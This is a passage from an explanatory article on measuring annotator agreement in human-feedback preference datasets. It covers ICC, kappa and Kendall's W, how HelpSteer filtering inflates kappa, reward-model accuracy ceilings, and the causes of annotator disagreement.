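For numerical ratings, researchers in psychology and medicine more often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Ratings vary partly because some responses are better than others and partly because annotators differ about the same response. The ICC is the share of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from the items:

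ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

If the variance between responses is 0.9 and the variance among ratings of the same response is 1.1, the ICC is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45. Hughes shows that alpha with the interval distance estimates the same quantity as the simplest form of the ICC. The two estimates are nearly equal on large samples, but on the ten ratings above, the standard ICC estimate is 0.09 and alpha is −0.09, which is another sign that ten ratings can establish little.

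Because the ICC is a ratio, it depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If annotators' ratings of the same response have a variance of 0.5, their ICC is 0.75 on responses that range from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 1.5 between them. On responses from a single strong model, with a variance of 0.25, it is only 0.33, although the annotators are just as precise. This is the counterpart of the prevalence effect for kappa, and it makes ICCs from different datasets hard to compare.

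James sorts several versions of the ICC by which annotators rated which items. The one-way version is for projects in which a different set of annotators rated each item, as is usual in crowdsourcing. The two-way versions require the same annotators to rate every item. One two-way version measures absolute agreement, and another measures consistency, which ignores a constant difference between annotators.

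Suppose one annotator rates four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more generous one rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The consistency ICC is 1, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77 and interval alpha is 0.71. The relevant figure depends on how the developer builds the preference pairs. If both ratings in a pair come from the same annotator, the generosity cancels out and consistency is enough. If they come from different annotators, the responses rated by the generous one will win too often. A consistency ICC won't show this problem, so absolute agreement is needed. If a report gives an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it accounts for differences in generosity.

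### One label or an average

Many projects collect several ratings for each response and train on the average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average is more reliable than any single rating. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one label, the reliability of an average of k labels is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The ICC of averaged ratings follows from the definition of the ICC, because averaging k ratings leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the variance within items by k. In the example with an ICC of 0.45, averaging three ratings reduces the variance within items from 1.1 to 0.37, which raises the ICC to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.37) = 0.71. Five ratings raise it to 0.80, but reaching 0.90 would take 11 ratings per response.

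A developer could truthfully report either 0.45, which describes a typical annotator, or 0.80, which describes the averages, for the same five ratings. If the released dataset contains averages, 0.80 is the relevant figure for someone who trains on them. If most items have a single label and only the test items have five, the figure for the dataset is 0.45. James cites Wong and Paritosh, who argue in their work on "k-rater reliability" that single-annotator figures often understate the stability of combined labels.

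Cronbach's alpha, an older coefficient that is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha, also describes averages. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it for that purpose but not as a measure of agreement. It equals 1 for the strict and generous annotators above.

The formula assumes that annotators make independent errors. If they all rate long answers higher, that preference does not average out. It adds to the variance between items, which raises the reliability of both single labels and averages. The formula also assumes a plain average of all the labels, so it does not cover the method used for HelpSteer3-Preference, which averages only the three scores closest to one another and so removes disagreement before averaging. For such methods, and for majority votes, a developer can measure reliability directly by having a second group label the same items, combining each group's labels in the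 same way and comparing the results.

### Rankings

Some annotators rank several responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how far m annotators agree on the order of n items:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Each response's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. If three annotators rank four responses and the totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, then the mean is 7.5, S is 35, and W is 420 / 540 = 0.78.

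W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but it does not correct for chance. When people rank at random, W averages 1/3 for three people and 1/2 for two. A W of 0.5 is therefore mediocre for ten annotators and no better than chance for two. The average correlation between the annotators' rankings, (m × W − 1) / (m − 1), is 0 on average when people rank at random, and in the example it is 0.67.

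### Where the thresholds come from

Most papers use one of two conventions to judge whether a value such as 0.45 is good. The first comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which divides kappa into bands: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. The paper is about statistical methods for analysing disagreement, and the bands take up a few lines. Landis and Koch introduced them to keep their wording consistent when discussing a single example, in which two neurologists judged from patients' records how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. The paper contains no evidence that the boundaries between bands separate data that is fit for a given use from data that is not.

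The second convention comes from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, which advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. He wrote for scholars who code newspapers and broadcasts and then publish conclusions about them. His threshold is higher because he and Hayes ask whether the remaining errors are tolerable for the analysis that follows. They dismiss as irrelevant the test of whether agreement is better than chance.

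How much agreement is enough depends on the analysis, and neither convention covers training a reward model. A scholar who counts the violent scenes in 200 broadcasts may reach the wrong conclusion because of a few dozen bad labels. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and random errors in them partly cancel, so labels that fail Krippendorff's test may still be useful. But errors that annotators share do not cancel, so a model may learn the wrong preferences even from labels that pass. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a page of statistical teaching notes, says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use of the assessment, and AgreeStat expects benchmarks to differ between fields. Nobody has yet derived a benchmark for preference data from the performance of the trained model.

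A developer who does adopt a threshold should compare it with the confidence interval, not just the estimate. Zapf and colleagues point out that to show agreement above 0.6, the lower end of the interval must be above 0.6. In the newspaper example, alpha was 0.76 and the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff put the chance that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. Those figures come from the method of drawing pairs, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

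The threshold must also be applied to the right quantity, either the reliability of a single label or that of an average. Landis and Koch would call a single-label reliability of 0.45 only "moderate", but the average of five such labels reaches Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

### Choosing a statistic

The table below extends James's guide to cover the label formats and annotation designs common in human-feedback datasets. Every statistic in it needs a confidence interval, calculated by resampling items, or by resampling prompts if each prompt produced several comparisons.

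| Label format | Annotation design | Suitable statistic | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice or category | The same two annotators label every test item | Scott's pi or Cohen's kappa | The table of counts |
| Forced choice or category | Several annotators, equal numbers of labels, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha | How often annotators were unanimous |
| Forced choice or category | Unequal numbers of labels, or gaps | Nominal alpha | Missing labels by type of prompt |
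| Rare harm label | Any | Nominal alpha, or kappa for two annotators | Agreement on the harmful label alone |
| Graded preference | Two annotators | Weighted kappa | The weights, and unweighted kappa for which response won |
| Graded preference | Many annotators, with or without gaps | Ordinal alpha | The distance function, and nominal alpha for which response won |
| Rating scale, one label used per item | Different annotators for each item | One-way ICC or interval alpha | The spread of ratings |
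| Rating scale, one label used per item | The same annotators rate every item | Two-way ICC for absolute agreement | Each annotator's average rating |
| Rating scale, labels averaged | Several annotators per item | ICC for averages | The single-label ICC and the number of labels averaged |
| Ranking | The same annotators rank all responses to a prompt | Kendall's W | The number of annotators and the average correlation between rankings |

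## Agreement figures published for preference datasets, and what they imply for a reward model

Published agreement figures for preference data mostly take two forms. Older projects reported the percentage of forced choices on which two people picked the same response. The more recent HelpSteer datasets come with a weighted kappa for graded scales. The percentages are easier to interpret because the older projects' developers removed less data before calculating them.

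### Forced choices, 2019 to 2022

In OpenAI's early paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four texts. Five people answered each question in a 5% sample, and two of the paper's authors labelled 100 of these questions. Any two annotators agreed 38% of the time on continuations meant to have positive sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. An author and an annotator agreed 44% and 38% of the time, respectively. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts agreement between the researchers themselves at about 60%.

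OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), compared two summaries at a time. Excluding comparisons where either person was indifferent, agreement was 73 ± 4% among the researchers and 77 ± 2% between researchers and annotators. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of 72.6 ± 1.5% among the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3 ± 1.3% among a separate group who had labelled none of it.

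*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, for which agreement was lower. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on about 320 of its test examples.

| Project | Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Kappa, if options are equally common |
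|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, sentiment | Annotators with each other | 4 | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, summaries | Annotators with each other | 4 | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Annotators with researchers | 2 | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI 2020, training data | Annotators with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
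| InstructGPT | Annotators of the training data | 2 | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Held-out annotators | 2 | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic HH | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | About 63% | 0.26 |

The last column converts the agreement figures to kappa, which none of these projects published. With two options, kappa is 2P − 1, where P is the agreement as a proportion, and with four it is (P − 0.25) / 0.75. Both formulas assume that annotators chose each position equally often and that there were no ties. A modest imbalance makes little difference. If both annotators chose one position 55% of the time, 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.45 instead of 0.46.

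Converting agreement to kappa matters most when the number of options changes. Researchers in 2019 agreed 60% of the time with four options, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.47. That is almost the same as the kappa for 2020, although raw agreement that year was much higher, at 73%.

On the Landis and Koch scale, all eight of these kappas would be "moderate" or lower. How each team chose its annotators is more informative than these labels. In the 2020 project, OpenAI kept only annotators who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, showed them cases of disagreement, and dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators could also discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The 77% figure therefore partly reflects this selection and training. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote rather than by agreement, on the theory that good writers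 would also be good judges.

The 63% figure for HH also calls for caution because it comes from only 320 examples. If these were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually poor, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But they had excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which probably raised agreement.

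Agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a weaker model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, so a figure can be much higher when labels are not independent.

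*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, shows the same pattern with a different statistic. Three people judged each comparison between finished models, and Meta measured their agreement with AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that counts near misses on a graded scale as partial agreement. Agreement was lower when two models were evenly matched, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, than when one was clearly better. Because these comparisons tested finished models, they don't directly measure agreement on the labels Meta trained on. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a user study, reports AC2 values between 0.52 and 0.87 for people's ratings of conversations with an assistant. Like AC1 values, these aren't comparable with kappas.

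If annotators agree less when two responses are close in quality, a developer may see agreement fall as its models improve, even though its annotators are as careful as before, because both responses to a typical prompt will be good and the choice between them will be harder. Bai and colleagues found something similar with their reward model, which was less accurate when they tested it only on pairs in which both responses had high scores.

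### Filtering in the HelpSteer datasets

Reported agreement is much higher for NVIDIA's three recent datasets, measured with quadratic-weighted kappa. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness.

The first helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.465. NVIDIA and its labelling contractor, Scale AI, then clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and removed the work of annotators they did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. They then deleted the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, they discarded about half the annotations.

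Part of the first increase may be a real improvement, because clearer guidelines can make people more consistent. The last step only deleted samples, so it could not have improved anyone's judgement.

| Attribute | First ratings | After better guidelines and removal of outliers | After the final filter | Gain from the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
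| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

The final filter used only the helpfulness ratings. Selecting on them would explain why agreement rose almost as much for correctness as for helpfulness, which are nearly the same thing in this dataset, and hardly at all for complexity and verbosity.

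Agreement on coherence is probably also low because the final data contained few incoherent responses for annotators to identify. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and any chance-corrected statistic falls when nearly all the items are alike.

HelpSteer2 uses Cohen's kappa rather than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because its 1,000 annotators seldom rated the same samples, although sparse overlap is usually the reason to choose one of the other two. The paper does not explain how it obtained a single figure from so many annotators. If it pooled their ratings as though they came from one "first" and one "second" annotator, the result would be close to Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha.

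Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons of the same responses, on the scale from −3 to +3 that HelpSteer3-Preference later adopted. They report the effect of each stage of filtering on kappa:

| Dataset | All annotations | Three closest annotations, wide spreads removed | Ties also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
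| HelpSteer3-Preference | Not reported | 0.890 | Not reported separately |

The developers discarded the 10% of pairs whose three closest annotations were more than two points apart. They also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose averages rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of those collected.

The newer HelpSteer3-Preference went through similar filters, but its paper gives no kappa for the raw annotations. Wang and colleagues attribute its kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but without a raw figure, readers cannot tell how much each contributed. The paper also compares 0.890 with HelpSteer2-Preference's 0.878, although it says its own analysis includes ties and the older figure excludes them. If 0.890 includes ties, the fair comparison is with 0.843.

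The three subsets that Scale AI managed have kappas of 0.894 to 0.897. The multilingual subset, which a different company managed, has a kappa of 0.857. Its annotators more often gave cautious answers near the middle of the scale. This would reduce the variation between pairs and lower kappa even if the annotators were just as consistent.

The developers give sensible reasons for filtering. The HelpSteer2 paper argues that noisy ratings can make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score. It also acknowledges that people may disagree because their preferences differ, and presents the two-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the developers wanted to avoid training on pairs whose correct label they could not estimate with confidence. Wang and colleagues add that a large disagreement may mean the task was too subjective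 or somebody overlooked something important.

In the 2020 summarisation project, attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate (the training experiments are discussed later). *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a model trained only on comparisons with high agreement may learn only superficial differences between summaries.

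Even if filtering improves training, it changes what the agreement figure means.

### How random labels can produce high agreement

Suppose three people label preference pairs by tossing coins. Any two of them match half the time, so kappa is 0. But with only two possible labels, at least two of the three people must match on each pair. If the developer keeps two matching labels for each pair and calls the third an outlier, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, even though the labels are still worthless.

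The HelpSteer filters are less extreme than this, but we can calculate their effect on random clicks. Suppose that three annotators label each pair, each picking one of the six grades (−3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3) at random. In 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations, the three grades are within two points of one another, so the pair survives the first filter. Among the surviving pairs, quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.83.

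Six of the 60 combinations mix −1 and 1 and so round to zero. Removing them leaves 54 and raises kappa to 0.86. With the grades renumbered from 1 to 6, the two kappa values are 0.76 and 0.77.

HelpSteer2-Preference reached 0.843 and 0.878 after the same two stages. The filters therefore almost guarantee high values, so the filtered figures can't show that the annotators were reliable. The raw kappa of 0.489 is evidence of reliability, because random clicks would give a raw kappa of 0.

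The first filter discarded 10% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, but would discard 72% if each pair had three annotators answering at random. This comparison overstates how far the real agreement exceeds chance, because some pairs had four or five annotations. With five, at least three must favour the same response, and three grades on the same side of zero are at most two points apart. A pair with five valid annotations therefore always passes the filter, even if all five people answered at random.

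The filters also remove every pair on which the three retained annotators chose different responses. Grades that favour different responses are either more than two points apart or a mixture of −1 and 1, which rounds to zero, and the developers exclude both cases from training. Agreement on which response won is therefore 100% by construction, and the final 0.878 measures only how closely the annotators agree on how much better it was.

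Most reward models learn mainly from which response won, so agreement on the winner matters most for training them. Here, only the raw annotations could show how high that agreement is. The raw weighted kappa of 0.489 doesn't show it because, as the earlier example of graded preferences showed, annotators can have the same weighted kappa whether they agree completely on the winner or very little.

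### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs it has not seen, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response a person chose. If people disagree, no model can match every label. Annotators' agreement therefore puts limits on the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach.

Suppose a large pool of annotators label pairs of responses independently. For a given pair, let q be the share who would choose the more popular response. The pair's margin, m, is 2q − 1, which is 0 if opinion is evenly divided and 1 if everyone agrees.

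Two people drawn at random both choose the popular response with probability q², and both choose the other one with probability (1 − q)². The probability that they agree is therefore

q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + m²) / 2

The average of this over the dataset is the pairwise agreement P, so the average of m² is 2P − 1. For balanced forced choices, 2P − 1 is also the kappa.

The best possible model always picks the popular response. It matches one new person's label with probability q, or (1 + m) / 2, so the ceiling is

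C = (1 + average of m) / 2

Agreement fixes the average of m², but the ceiling depends on the average of m. Because m lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than m², so the average of m is at least 2P − 1. It is also at most √(2P − 1), because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Putting both limits into the formula for C gives

P ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

If P is 63%, then 2P − 1 is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%. The next table gives the range for other levels of agreement.

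| Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 63% | 75.5% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 65% | 77.4% |
| 72.6% | 0.45 | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| 77.3% | 0.55 | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 85% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 97.4% |

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If a reward model correctly predicts 73% of single labels from such annotators, it may have learned all it can from the labels, or it may be more than ten points below the highest achievable accuracy. The agreement figure alone doesn't show which. If the model scored 90%, however, something would be wrong. It may have seen the test pairs during training, or the developer may have removed difficult pairs from the test.

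A reward model can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another. A typical annotator matches another annotator's label with probability P, while a model that has learned the majority view can reach C, which is usually higher. Such a result is no cause for suspicion, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has discovered something the annotators missed.

The limits apply to single labels from the same pool of annotators on unfiltered pairs. Developers often use easier tests. The 2020 summarisation team chose between reward models using only the validation labels that annotators had given with high confidence. HelpSteer2-Preference's 352 validation pairs passed the same filters as its training pairs. A high score on either set is compatible with a lower ceiling for ordinary comparisons.

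On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, NVIDIA's strongest reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% on the main test, where the better response is usually clear. It scored 67.4% on "Prior Sets", an optional category drawn from the test sets of older preference datasets. The HelpSteer2 paper lists no model scoring above 78.2% in that category. Disagreement among the original annotators may partly explain the lower scores, but those datasets also used different instructions and annotators from HelpSteer2, and a model trained on one standard of "better" will lose points when tested on another.

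Anthropic's 63% can only illustrate the formula, because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and the derivation applies only to two people from the same pool. If the crowdworkers all agreed with one another on every pair, a model could predict them perfectly even if the researchers agreed with them on only 63%. With two pools, only the lower limit holds, so the ceiling for predicting crowdworkers could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more than the researchers did, as expected of a model trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

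### Two datasets with the same agreement

The width of the range matters because datasets at its two ends need different treatment. Two invented datasets each have 10,000 pairs, with one label per pair and 63% pairwise agreement.

In the evenly noisy dataset, every pair has a better response, and each annotator picks it 75.5% of the time. Two annotators are both right on 57% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on 63%. About 2,450 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and any label is equally likely to be wrong.

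The mixed dataset is a larger version of the earlier coin-toss example. Everyone recognises the winner in 2,600 pairs (26%), and the labels on those pairs are all correct. The labels on the other 7,400 (74%) are coin tosses and contain no information.

A well-trained reward model would score responses very differently in the two datasets. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75.5% probability corresponds to a score difference of about 1.13 points, so the better response in every pair of the evenly noisy dataset should score higher by that amount. In the mixed dataset, the better response should score much higher in each clear pair, and the two responses should score almost the same in the other pairs.

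The developer should also spend money differently on the two datasets. For the evenly noisy dataset, more labels per pair are worth buying, because the majority of three annotators is right 85% of the time and the majority of five 90%. For the mixed dataset, a majority vote doesn't help on the pairs where each annotator's choice is random. Extra labels can help to identify the clear pairs, but the developer may gain more by collecting new pairs with a real difference between the responses.

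Three labels per pair can't show which kind of dataset one has, but four can. With two options, three labels are either unanimous or split two to one. If they are unanimous, all three comparisons between labels match; if they are split, only one does. The average agreement P therefore fixes the share of unanimous pairs at (3P − 1) / 2, which is 44.5% for any dataset with three labels per pair and 63% agreement.

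| Labels collected | Result | Evenly noisy dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Same | 63% | 63% |
| Three | Unanimous | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Four | Unanimous | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| Four | Three to one | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| Four | Two to two | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| Ceiling against one new label | | 75.5% | 63% |

About 260 pairs with four labels each would give an 80% chance of distinguishing the two datasets at the conventional 5% significance level. That is about 1,040 labels, a small addition to a project of 10,000. The developer would need to choose the pairs at random. HelpSteer2 added annotators to samples on which the first three disagreed, and counting splits only on those samples would exaggerate the share of divided pairs.

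Filtering also affects the two datasets differently. If the developer collects three labels per pair and keeps only the unanimous pairs, reported agreement is 100% for both. In the evenly noisy dataset, 97% of the retained labels are right, but a new annotator would agree with only 74% of them, because annotators are right only 75.5% of the time. In the mixed dataset, 58% of the retained pairs are clear and the rest are coin tosses that happened to match, so a new annotator would agree with 79%. The developer could estimate these agreement rates by asking new annotators to label a sample of the filtered pairs, but not by recalculating kappa from the labels that survived the filter.

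The 2020 summarisation project published enough to try this kind of test on real data. Its annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. On comparisons that several people had labelled, a single annotator's label matched the researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common label among three annotators matched it 77% of the time. The researcher's choice can serve as the fourth label.

If every comparison were equally noisy, each annotator would be right about 83% of the time, and the majority of three would match a fourth person's label on 78% of comparisons. If the data were a mixture of clear cases and coin tosses, the majority would match the fourth label on 72%, the same as a single annotator. The reported 77% is close to the first prediction. This suggests that most comparisons had a better summary that annotators could usually recognise, and that collecting several labels for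 each would have been worthwhile. OpenAI usually collected only one so that it could label more comparisons.

The result is tentative because it depends on treating the researchers as members of the same pool as the annotators, even though the researchers had trained and selected the annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also does not say how many comparisons the 77% is based on. If the true figure were 75%, the data would be about halfway between the two extremes.

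## Why agreement does not prove labels right, and disagreement does not prove them wrong

Reliable labels are not always valid, because annotators can agree by making the same mistake. Careful annotators can also disagree.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose two teams label pairs of answers to factual questions. Each pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, and the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs. Members of the first team don't check facts and pick the longer answer 90% of the time. Members of the second team do check facts. Each picks the correct answer 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently.

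| | Agreement between two members | Kappa | Correct labels | Correct after a majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team, prefers length | 82% | 0.64 | 50% | 50% |
| Second team, checks facts | 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 94% |

On the Landis and Koch scale, the first team's agreement is "substantial" and the second's is "fair", yet the first team's labels contain no information about which answer is correct. Collecting more labels per pair from the first team would not help, because its members make the same errors.

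A shared preference for confident or flattering answers would have the same effect. If the developer released the responses, readers can detect a preference for length by counting how often the longer response won. Flattery and false confidence are harder to count, so somebody has to check a sample of responses against outside sources.

AI models used as annotators can also agree closely for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) derived labels from eight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, counting the response that was more predictable to each model as its preference. Weighted kappa between models was above 0.8 in all but one of the pairings tested, compared with only 0.43 to 0.48 between people labelling the same data. But the models agreed with the human labels less than people agreed with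 one another.

Most of these pairings compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, so high agreement is to be expected. The models were also small, and larger ones agreed with people more. Still, a developer who reported only the kappa of 0.8 would make the AI labels look much better than the human ones.

### Four causes of disagreement

Annotators disagree for at least four reasons. An annotator may make a mistake, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The instructions may be unclear, so that one annotator takes "better" to mean more accurate and another takes it to mean easier to read. An annotator may have no settled opinion and choose differently on another day. Annotators may also hold different values, for example about whether an assistant should joke about religion.

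| Cause | If the same annotator sees the item again | If the instructions become clearer | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label usually changes | Little effect | Recheck, or take a majority vote |
| Unclear instructions | The label usually stays the same | Disagreement shrinks | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
| No settled opinion | The label often changes | Little effect | Offer a "no preference" option, or drop the item |
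| Different values | The label usually stays the same | Disagreement remains | Keep both labels |

An annotator who labels the same item differently the second time may have made a slip or may have no settled opinion. Asking for an explanation is often enough to distinguish the two, since someone who misread a response will usually admit it on a second look. Repeated labeling does not reveal confusion about instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent while measuring something the developer did not intend. They recommend looking for such cases by interviewing annotators and testing whether particular items work differently for different groups of people.

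### Relabelling the same data in two forms

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people label the same data twice to find out whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the labelling form. They recruited 33 computer science students to label 720 response pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with two students per pair. In one round, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together, chose A, B or neither, and recorded the size of the difference. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

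Students agreed with each other about as much on ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) as on graded preferences (0.43). This does not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

The verdicts often differed, however. A student's direct choice matched the response that the same student had rated higher on only 60% of pairs. Two different students' direct choices matched on 59%. By this measure, changing the form altered the verdict about as often as changing the person did. The difference is somewhat larger in weighted kappa, which treats "neither" as a halfway answer. Kappa was 0.50 for one student across the two forms and 0.40 for two students using the same form.

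Students also disagreed about mostly different items in the two rounds. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when its two labels were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two rounds was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that difficulty depends more on task design than on the individual items.

The experiment cannot show that changing the form caused these changes, because no student repeated the same form. With only two labels per item, a single mistake can make an item look ambiguous in one round and clear in the next. The overlap is also above chance, since unrelated sets of about 10% and 13% of the items would overlap by roughly 0.11.

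Disagreement between two annotators is a poor guide to which items are ambiguous. A developer who deletes every pair on which they disagreed will delete a different set if annotators label the pairs again using a different form.

### Asking the same annotator twice

The missing control is a test of within-annotator consistency, in which annotators label the same items again, unchanged. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues ran such a test on four language tasks in *Consistency is Key* (2025). Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). The two rounds were two weeks apart, with 50 items per task, and 16 of the 30 crowdworkers who began completed both.

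Annotators repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time, so about one answer in four changed. A few careless people can't explain this, because individual annotators' rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. But Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so annotators would probably change fewer answers across a complete dataset. None of the four tasks involved comparing AI responses.

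Asking annotators to label the same item twice also helps explain why they disagree with each other. Suppose every annotator has a 70% chance of calling a certain post offensive each time they see it. Two annotators will then disagree about it 42% of the time, and one annotator asked twice will also give two different answers 42% of the time. If instead half the annotators always call the post offensive and the other half never do, two annotators will disagree about half the time, but nobody will change their answer. So if annotators disagree with each other more often than they change their own answers, there must be lasting differences between them.

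The next table applies this reasoning to the published figures. The last column is the rate of changed answers divided by the rate of disagreement between people, which gives the share of disagreement that inconsistency alone could explain.

| Task | Possible labels | Two annotators disagreed | One annotator changed the answer | Share that inconsistency could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
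| Sentiment | 3 | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Entailment | 3 | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

These shares have wide margins of error because they come from only sixteen annotators and 50 items per task. People who remember their first answer will also seem more consistent than they are, and those who change their minds after more thought will count as inconsistent.

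Lasting differences between people account for the largest share of disagreement on entailment, even though researchers tend to treat entailment as objective and offensiveness and sentiment as subjective. These differences need not concern values, since people may understand differently what it means for one sentence to follow from another.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the same two measures to sort individual items. If annotators disagree about an item, their scheme calls it subjective when each annotator repeats their own answer when asked again, and ambiguous or difficult when annotators often change their answers. To test the scheme, two researchers independently labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the two agreement measures. The scheme may be wrong, but the test was also weak, because the kappa between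 the two researchers ranged from 0.47 for entailment to 0.02 for anaphora.

Few published papers report within-annotator consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did, over half of them on machine translation. Many of these papers had annotators label the same items twice in a single session, when they may remember their earlier answers. Two papers varied the time between labelings and found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

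### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and conclude from inconsistency that many labels record no preference at all. They build on the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers.

Few human-feedback datasets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and PRISM, where about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. Both datasets use a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to score how similar in meaning each annotator's prompts were, with 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15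 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

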